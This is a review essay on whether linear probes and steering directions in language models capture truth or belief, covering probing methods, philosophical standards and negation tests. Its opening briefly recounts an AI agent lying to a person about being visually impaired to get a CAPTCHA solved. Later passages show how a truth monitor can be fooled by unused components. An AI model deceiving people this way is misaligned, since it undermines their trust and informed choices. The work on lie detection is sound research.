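# Whether linear representations reflect what a language model believes and how it decides

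## Directions, probes and the claims made for them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, all of which can be recorded by anyone with a copy of the model. Researchers have repeatedly found that some fixed weighted sum of these numbers is high for true statements and low for false ones. Other sums separate one choice from another. These findings don't establish that such a sum represents the model's belief or decision, because a sum that tracks truth may have no effect on the output, and even one that does affect it may be tracking something merely correlated with truth.

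Much of the interest in probes comes from a wish to catch lies. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision, after writing in a private note that it should not reveal it was a robot. The note exposed the lie, and a probe of the model's internal state might expose one when there is no such note. Probes might also show when a model's explanation omits what drove its decision. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. Race or gender could drive the recommendation without appearing in those reasons, and the text alone would not show it.

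### From text to output scores

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector at one token after layer $\ell$:

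$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(The notation omits the earlier tokens' vectors, which attention also uses, and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel in which any later layer can use what an earlier layer added, unless something in between cancels it. From here on, "activation" means the vector at one token and one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

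After the last layer $L$, the model uses the final token's vector $h_L$ to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The logit is $z_t = u_t \cdot h_L$, where $u_t$ is a learned vector for that token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

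Often only two answers matter, such as "true" and "false". Researchers then track the logit margin between them:

$$m = z_A - z_B = (u_A - u_B) \cdot h_L$$

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it also exposes components that push against the right answer. The formula implies that the choice between two answers is a position along one direction at the end of the network, but this isn't guaranteed in the middle layers, where most probing takes place.

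### Directions and probes

A direction is a fixed vector $v$ in the space of activations, and the position of an activation $h$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot h = \sum_i v_i h_i$ (divided by the length of $v$, if the units matter). Single entries of a residual stream vector have no special standing because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate every vector in the residual stream, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour.

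A linear probe is a small separate classifier. Its inputs are activations, never the text, and it computes

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". To find the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, a researcher collects activations for statements with known labels and usually runs logistic regression. This converts the score $s$ into a probability that the statement is true, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

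There is a cruder method that needs no fitting at all. Take the average activation over true statements, $\mu_+$, and subtract the average over false ones, $\mu_-$:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Marks and Tegmark explain why this difference of means can disagree with logistic regression. Suppose activations also vary with a second feature, such as topic, whose direction is not at right angles to that of truth. Logistic regression tilts $w$ so that topic interferes less with the score. The tilted probe classifies better, but it no longer points in the direction in which activations vary with truth. The difference of means still does, as long as topic varies independently of truth in the data. To classify more statements of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark restore the tilt by scoring with $\Sigma^{-1}v$ instead of $v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class.

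A probe's accuracy depends on where $b$ puts the cut-off. AUROC does not. It is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

AUROC is the share of true-false pairs in which the probe scores the true statement higher. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a probe can reach 1.0 and still mislabel half of a balanced set if a bad offset puts every score on the same side of the zero threshold.

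### Changing activations

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the activation along that direction partway through a run and let the later layers compute with the result.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes the component along the direction and keeps everything at right angles to it:

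$$\tilde h = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Every input is now at zero along $v$. Zero is not necessarily neutral, though, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute an average over a dataset.

Patching avoids invented values by borrowing from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second, which yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation swapped for its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that tells the two prompts apart. One can also swap only the component along a direction, with $h_1$ the saved activation and $h_2$ the current one:

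$$\tilde h = h_2 + \frac{v \cdot h_1 - v \cdot h_2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Patching is useful because it controls for what the two prompts share. Both are in English, name a landmark and call for a city, so the swap tests only what differs between them. For the same reason, it will miss any component that responds to the shared features.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis says that every feature a model uses is a direction, so a single exception would make it false. The usual counterexample is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version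 says that some features are directions, which is close to unfalsifiable because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

Lee and colleagues would rather tie each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. With those fixed, a feature $y$ has a linear representation if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ keep the expected prediction error within a stated tolerance:

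$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

That claim is only about reading the representation. Lee and colleagues treat use of the representation as a second claim with its own test. The popular statement of the hypothesis combines both claims, that position along the direction measures the concept and that adding the direction changes behaviour to match.

Steering vectors and probe weights should be kept separate because they are different kinds of mathematical object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a steering vector is a displacement, whereas probe weights are a rule for turning an activation into a number. If we double the first entry of every activation and halve the model weights that multiply it, the model's outputs stay the same. But the first entry of the steering vector must double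 to have the same effect as before, while the first entry of the probe's weights must halve to give the same reading. Both objects are lists of the same length, so either can be added to an activation, but in general they are different lists. "The truth direction" may therefore refer to two different directions, one good for reading activations and the other for changing the output.

### Four claims

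A claim to have found a truth direction or a decision direction could mean any of four things, and people easily shift from one meaning to another when discussing it.

The most modest claim is that the information is *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover it. The evidence for this is a good score on statements not used to fit the probe, plus a check that the probe is not so flexible that it could fit any labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual check, in which the same probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy on them is subtracted from its accuracy on the real ones. A poor score does not prove that the information is absent, because the model may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Readability is enough for some purposes. For example, an alarm for deceptive behaviour can work on a signal the model never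 uses, as long as the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour.

A probe score cannot establish that the model *uses* the information, because that is a causal claim. Activations may contain leftovers of earlier computation that no later layer uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats a readout combined with steering as a stronger test than either alone. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention that changes the output in the way the claim predicts. The intervention must also cover all of the targeted property and spare unrelated information, two requirements cited in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). A direction the model uses can look unused if some of the property survives, and damage to other information can make an unused direction look used. Even when a removal meets both requirements, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model did not use the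 direction, as Barez and colleagues stress, because the model may carry the same information by a second route.

Calling a direction *belief-like* is a claim about both what it represents and what role it plays in the model. A direction might affect output in every task and still track how familiar a sentence is, or what most people would say. The evidence must therefore show that the direction tracks truth, gives consistent results for negations and paraphrases, and guides output in tasks other than labelling sentences true or false.

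The final claim is that the direction determines this particular output. Suppose a model generally uses a truth direction, but the prompt instructs it to answer "false" to everything. The activation along that direction may then have its usual value and make no difference to the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that true beliefs would help both a model that tells the truth and a model that deceives, even though the two would produce different text. The evidence therefore has to come from the specific prompt. A researcher patches the direction on that prompt and checks whether the logit margin changes sign, since a margin that falls from 5 to 3 leaves the answer unchanged.

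What activation patching tests depends on which run supplies the activation. Inserting an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can disagree. If the output needs both A and B, inserting A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either one is enough, inserting A restores the behaviour, but corrupting A has no effect. Neither test shows whether its result holds for other kinds of prompts.

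One of these claims can be true of a direction when another is false. For example, the direction $u_A - u_B$ at the last layer determines every choice between answers A and B, by the definition of the margin, but no one would call it a belief.

### A worked example with two numbers

In a simple hypothetical model, the activation has two entries, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. Every true statement produces $(1, 1)$ and every false one produces $(-1, -1)$. The model outputs "true" if $h_1$ is positive and "false" if it is negative, and does not use $h_2$.

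A probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$ uses only the second entry of the activation. It scores 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, so its accuracy is 100% and its AUROC is 1.0 on both old and new statements. If we change the second entry for a true statement from 1 to −1, the activation becomes $(1, -1)$ and the probe classifies the statement as false, but the model still answers "true". The probe can therefore read whether a statement is true from an entry that the model does not use to answer.

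More labelled statements would not help. A probe with $b = 0$ scores $w_1 + w_2$ on true statements and the negative of that on false ones, so any weights with a positive sum classify perfectly. The weights $w = (-1, 2)$ are one example. Steering a true statement along this direction with $\alpha = 2$ changes its activation from $(1,1)$ to $(1,1) + 2(-1,2) = (-1, 5)$. This raises the probe's score from 1 to 11 but flips the model's answer to "false".

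The difference of means does better. It gives $(2, 2)$, which points along $(1, 1)$. Adding $2(1,1)$ to a false statement turns $(-1,-1)$ into $(1,1)$, which is exactly the activation of an ordinary true statement, and the output flips. But $(1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and only the first component affects the output. Adding $2(1,0)$ alone produces the same flip, while adding $2(0,1)$ alone produces none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a component like the second "causally disconnected". The successful flip therefore shows that the direction contains something the model uses, but not that the model uses all of it.

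A monitor along $(1,1)$ can fail because it includes the second entry, which the model does not use. The monitor outputs the sign of $h_1 + h_2$, which agrees with the model as long as the two entries move together. If a new context shifts the second entry so that a true statement produces $(1, -3)$, the sum is −2 and the monitor outputs "false" while the model answers "true". Only inputs or edits that change the two entries separately would have revealed this weakness beforehand, and with thousands of entries, nobody knows in advance which ones to change separately.

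The example also doesn't establish that the first entry represents truth. It was built so that this entry determines every output, but if every true statement in the set was also familiar, "familiar" describes the entry just as well as "true". To distinguish the two, we would need true statements that are unfamiliar and false statements that people often repeat.

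## What counts as a belief, and why linear directions arise

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track truth, familiarity or majority opinion. Philosophers have long argued about what makes an inner state a belief, and some have adapted their answers to language models. Explanations of why a network trained only to predict text would develop a truth direction also suggest what that direction is likely to represent.

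### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no thresholds for meeting them.

*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to be right. If the readings are degrees of confidence, researchers need a scoring rule that rewards honest ones, such as the Brier score. For a confidence of $x$ in a statement, the penalty is $(1-x)^2$ if the statement is true and $x^2$ if it is false. Someone who thinks the statement has probability $p$ of being true expects a penalty of $p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$, which is smallest at $x = p$. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because the point of attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs well, and true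 beliefs explain that better than false ones.

Measuring a probe's accuracy requires statements whose truth is settled. This excludes claims such as "Humans have free will", even though we want to know a model's view on such questions. Among the statements that remain, the true ones are also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, so a high score doesn't show which of these properties the probe has found.

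*Coherence* means that the readings are consistent with logic and the rules of probability. Confidence in a statement and in its negation should add up to about 1, "A and B" should not score higher than "A", and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence can be tested without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, for example, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a test, however. A direction that tracked what is true in some other possible world would pass perfectly, because logic holds in that world too.

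*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for every subject. If true statements score high when they are about cities and low when they are about plants, a researcher could flip the sign for plants, but Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods. They admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject and still work well, but then we couldn't read its beliefs on a subject where we don't already know the answers. Uniformity alone is weak evidence of belief, since a direction for sentence length could also be the same for every subject.

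*Use* means that the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. But models also use representations that aren't beliefs, such as whether a noun is plural, and use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing "people" from plural to singular inside the model should make "is" more likely than "are", but changing a belief has no fixed effect, because the result depends on what else the model is doing.

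To see how the standards work together, suppose researchers fit a direction on sentences about cities and convert its scores to probabilities (all figures here are invented). The direction classifies 97% of new city sentences correctly, but gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.8. The model may have a false belief, or the direction may track what most people would say, including a common mistake. Coherence doesn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the 0.2 probability that the direction gives to "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". Uniformity doesn't distinguish them either. The same direction and cut-off classify 95% of medical statements correctly, which rules out a quirk of city sentences, but a direction that tracks popular opinion could also do this, since people have opinions about medicine too.

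Researchers could test whether the direction represents belief or popular opinion by looking at how the model uses it. They could put the Sydney sentence in a prompt that asks the model to book a flight to the seat of the Australian government. If the model books Sydney, but switches to Canberra when they push the activation towards "false", the direction is functioning as a belief, in this case a false one. If the model books Canberra with or without the push, and the push changes only its answer to "What do most people think the capital of Australia is?", the direction looks like a representation of popular opinion. A real experiment could easily give a result in between, with both the booking and the answer shifting a little.

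### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

Some critics think no such test could succeed, because a language model is not the kind of thing that can have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because basically all it does is predict sequences.

They reply that this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains and some of the time. A network trained to predict text might also track truth because doing so helps it predict. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), calls the question largely empirical. I think that is the right way to read their reply, which removes a reason for saying that models cannot have beliefs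 but gives no reason for saying that they do.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons a language model might track truth. Developers reward true answers in the later stages of training, and predicting the next word as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. The second reason is less obvious than it sounds because a lot of text is false, and a good predictor has to continue false text falsely. Tracking truth therefore helps prediction only if knowing whether the text so far is true helps predict what comes next.

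### Belief without an inner representation

Under the four standards, belief is something inside the model. Many philosophers and decision theorists instead attribute beliefs by interpreting the subject as a whole, often from behaviour alone. Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from their choices. For example, someone who prefers a bet that pays a dollar if it rains to one that pays a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. In 1973 Donald Davidson described "radical interpretation", in which an interpreter works out what a speaker believes, wants and means from the speaker's behaviour. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the same tradition. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the subject, including brain states, but the task was still to make sense of the whole person.

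On accounts like these, a model could believe that Paris is in France even if nothing inside it marks that sentence as true. Failing to find a truth direction would then not be evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation, but they argue for looking inside the model on practical grounds. Bets reveal what people believe because people want the money, and it is unclear whether a model would care about a payout. Asking the model is no better, because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, it will probably give whatever answer suits its training without consulting its internal state. Every prompt also adds context that may change the answer, so no wording can show what the model "really" thinks independent of context. But researchers can record and edit all of a model's activations, which they can't do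 with a human brain.

Part of this argument is out of date, because Herrmann and Levinstein were writing about models whose behaviour consisted of short texts. Models that work as agents on long tasks give an interpreter much more behaviour to interpret, although their actions also depend on context.

### Conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a model's activations represent a property, such as whether a word is a noun. This question is more general than whether models have beliefs. She takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into an experiment.

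The *information* condition is that activations carry information about the property. In information theory, entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and the information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is the amount by which they reduce it. A probe's average loss on new examples (measured in bits) gives a lower bound:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{probe loss}$$

For a balanced set of true and false statements, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true.

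Some theories hold that representing something is little more than carrying information about it. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), these theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire, and they make probes directly relevant to mental representation. But on Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing were simply carrying information in that sense, nothing could misrepresent the world.

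Harding adds two more conditions. *Use* requires that damaging the information makes the system worse at its task. The damage must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the readings of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. *Misrepresentation* requires that the activations can represent the property incorrectly, and the test is to correct the error. In her example, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that one property should correct the judgement.

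No experiment can try every plausible probe or protect every other property, so researchers approximate. Harding also leaves open which probes count as plausible stand-ins for what the later layers do.

The three conditions overlap with the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein match her information condition with accuracy, and say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. They consider misrepresentation redundant, because anything that labels statements true or false can mislabel one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects to tying representation to a particular task. The repair test is useful whether or not misrepresentation is one of the conditions, because almost any damage to a network can break a correct answer, while far fewer changes will fix a wrong one.

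### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers wants interpretability research to recover the propositions a model represents and its attitudes to them, as well as its concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It might also believe that proposition, have it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. His long-term project, which he calls thought logging, would produce a running list of such attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

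He avoids the question of whether machines have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

A truth direction would supply only part of an entry in such a log. The researcher takes the proposition from a sentence in the prompt and uses the direction to tell whether the model treats it as true, so the log would not include thoughts that no sentence in the prompt expresses. The researcher would also have to distinguish believing from supposing, which matters when a prompt asks the model to play a role.

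A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. Chalmers places standing beliefs of this kind in a network's weights, and active judgements in its activations. A truth probe reads activations, so it detects judgements, and two prompts may produce different judgements about the same sentence even if the probe works correctly. Chalmers suggests treating unstable verdicts like what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people who have no definite belief on some question. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time off their list of requirements for now, because philosophers agree less about such requirements and researchers still lack good ways to compare a model's beliefs at different times.

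### Why a predictor might encode truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest a reason truth would be useful for predicting text. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

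To check this on real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event mentioned was certain to have happened or certain not to have happened ("certain-false"). About 2.1% of the mentions were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This support is weaker than it looks, because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a certain-false event but no false statement.

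Their main evidence is a toy model. Each training text has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, which are a subject and an attribute followed by another subject and attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ the text is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise the text is false and both attributes are random draws from a set $\mathcal{A}$.

Consider a model that has memorised all the facts and has to predict the last token. If it can tell which kind of text it is reading, it predicts the correct attribute in a true text and spreads its bets evenly in a false one. Its average loss is then $(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$, since it loses nothing on true texts. A model that can't tell has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and shares the remaining $1-\rho$ among the others. When $\mathcal{A}$ is large, its extra loss is

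$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

With base-2 logarithms, that is 1 bit per text when half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. So encoding truth still helps a little when falsehoods are rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked at how a one-layer transformer does it. In the simplest version, every token has its own input direction and every attribute also has an output direction that raises its logit, all at right angles to one another. Attention averages over the tokens so far, after a learned matrix has transformed each one. That matrix acquires the following pattern:

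- for a subject such as France, it subtracts France's input direction and adds the output direction of the memorised attribute, Paris;
- for an attribute such as Rome, it adds the input direction of the matching subject, Italy, and subtracts Rome's output direction.

If we ignore differences in strength, the two contributions from "France Rome" add up to

$$-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$$

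where $e$ is an input direction and $u$ an output direction. This vector has length 2. For "France Paris" the same sum is $-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$, which is zero. A true pair cancels, and a false pair leaves a residue.

Each false pair leaves a different residue, so no fixed direction separates true from false before layer normalisation, which in this model divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose the vector also has a part of length 1 that is the same for every text, at right angles to the residue. After a true pair, the total length is 1, so the constant part stays at 1. After a false pair, the total length is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} = \sqrt5$, so the constant part shrinks to about 0.45. A cut-off of 0.7 along the constant part's direction then separates every true pair from every false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that true and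 false pairs in the toy model are linearly separable with normalisation but not without it.

The same step improves the prediction. After "France Paris Japan", Paris has cancelled out and Tokyo has the highest logit. After "France Rome Japan", Paris remains and ties with Tokyo, and the longer vector shrinks all the logits, which makes the prediction less confident.

In a fuller version, with learned embeddings and attention and 99% true texts, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500, at roughly the same time as the model stopped giving the correct attribute a high probability in false texts. When every training text was true, no truth direction emerged, as one would expect if the direction emerges because of the gain from detecting false texts. But in the simplest version, where attention is fixed, the direction emerged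 even when every text was true, so the cancelling pattern can also be a by-product of learning facts.

Small transformers with ordinary feed-forward layers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of English sentences, one type of fact at a time. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model. Its probability of naming a person's language correctly was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continued the pattern in its prompt would do the same. Adding three times the difference of means at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

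The toy model shows that a truth direction can arise from training on prediction alone, though Ravfogel and colleagues say this is probably not the only mechanism. The direction also represents something narrower than truth. In the toy world, an attribute counts as true if it usually follows the subject in training, so a falsehood repeated often enough would count as true. The two pairs in a text are also either both true or both false, so the direction might equally represent "this statement is correct" or "this is a reliable text". A model reading one false sentence in an otherwise accurate encyclopedia would need to distinguish the two. The simplest toy model also has no negation and only one type of fact, so it provides little evidence about coherence or uniformity.

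### The argument from architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on what the training text is like. Some parts of a transformer can only read activations linearly, including the step from the last layer to the logits and the step by which attention copies content from one token to another. They argue that if the model passes information through such a step, it has to put that information in a form that a linear readout can use.

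The proof is short. Let $W$ be the matrix of the linear step, and suppose that some weighted sum $\phi$ of its outputs gives the value of a feature. Then

$$\phi^\top W h = w^\top h, \qquad w = W^\top\phi$$

so the value depends only on the position of the activation $h$ along the fixed vector $w$. Two contexts with the same value can differ only at right angles to $w$. For a feature with two values, such as true and false, they conclude that one direction is enough.

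The theorem applies only to features that a linear step can already decode. It shows that these features have a fixed readout direction in every context, but not that truth is one of them. A transformer also has non-linear parts, and a model could use truth in its feed-forward layers, or to select which tokens to attend to, without ever making it available to a linear readout. Saurez and colleagues name this selection of tokens as a possible exception. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, the difference between true and false has no linear form until normalisation, a non-linear step, gives it one.

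Their experiment is good evidence for the weaker claim that linear readouts encourage linear encoding. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. On some training runs the model arranged the numbers in circles anyway, and on those runs the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a non-linear readout may or may not encode its answer linearly.

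They also classified descriptions using directions taken from single words. For example, "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should line up with the direction for "France". With no training, the best attention head in Llama-3-8B was right 83% of the time when choosing among five countries and 52% of the time among six emotions. They did not test truth as a feature.

### Features that are not single directions

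In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues report the strongest known exceptions to one-direction encoding: circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also show that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months, such as finding the day two days after Saturday. A single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Placing the days on a circle keeps them adjacent, but takes two numbers per day.

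Engels and colleagues took the circle to represent time continuously, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday would stand for a time between the two. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a steady speed, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning an hour moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for, say, a train, while steering along a direction off the circle shifted it by an hour or two.

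Seven states in a circle still take two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent them. This doesn't show that truth needs more than one dimension, because two values fit on a line. But if a probe returns 0.6 for an activation that lies between its true and false clusters, the score does not necessarily mean 60% confidence. With weekdays, uncertainty between two days mainly changed how far the activation lay from the centre of the circle, and did not move it from one day towards the other. Researchers have to test whether an intermediate truth score expresses doubt.

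### What matching proves when the map is non-linear

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with using more flexible tools to look for any features that aren't directions.

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "decide whether the statement is true, then choose the answer". The researcher looks for a reversible map $\phi$ that turns activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the step "is it true?". The test extends patching. The researcher applies $\phi$ to the activations from two inputs, swaps only those coordinates, maps back with $\phi^{-1}$ and lets the network finish. The researcher then compares the network's output with what the algorithm would output if that step had taken its value from the other input. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the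 share of cases in which the two outputs agree. When $\phi$ is a rotation, the test amounts to patching along directions.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. They need five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
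- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The first two explain much of the result. If every input leaves a distinct activation, the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's output and change the activation to one that makes the network produce it, so the researcher has put the algorithm into the map.

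This also happens in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues looked in language models for an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. When they used non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights on held-out examples. It also matched trained models too small to do the task, although less accurately.

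The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. On another task, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps, apparently because the trained maps were not powerful enough.

Unlike unrestricted maps, linear maps came close to a perfect match on the name task only in the fully trained model, and their match improved roughly as the model did. A linear match is therefore more informative than an unrestricted one, which is a good reason to test directions first. But it is not a reason to think that models encode truth linearly. If they don't, testing only directions may miss the representation, while allowing any map can produce a match even in a network with random weights.

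## Whether truth probes work on new kinds of statement

Even a probe restricted to directions can track something that merely accompanies truth in its training sentences. The easiest way to check is to test it on sentences of a different kind. Early results looked good, but they did not hold up when researchers added the word "not" to the sentences.

### A supervised probe and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Levinstein and Herrmann describe how it worked. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects (animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions), about half of them true, and recorded the activations they produced in Facebook's OPT-6.7B model. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one. They trained it on five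 subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that memorizing which statements about animals were true, for example, wouldn't help it classify statements about companies.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and added a seventh subject, capitals, that overlaps heavily with cities. Accuracy on the held-out subject ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for capitals. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had scored 81–83% on scientific facts scored 37–41% on the negated versions. For companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

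A probe that ignored the word "not" would label each negated statement the same as the original. It would then be right on the negation only when it was wrong on the original, which is about 18% of the time for scientific facts. A probe that handled "not" correctly would stay near 82%. The actual scores are below 50%, between these two figures but closer to the first.

More varied training helped less than one might expect. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all seven subjects, including the original scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The training data included the affirmative version of every fact in the test, but the probes still scored only 53–60% on negated facts.

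### Searching for truth without labels

Because people have to label its training statements, a supervised probe can learn only from questions that people can answer, and it learns to predict their labels, including the mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann found the debatable claim "Humans have five senses" among the scientific facts. Adding negated statements to the training data does not fix these problems.

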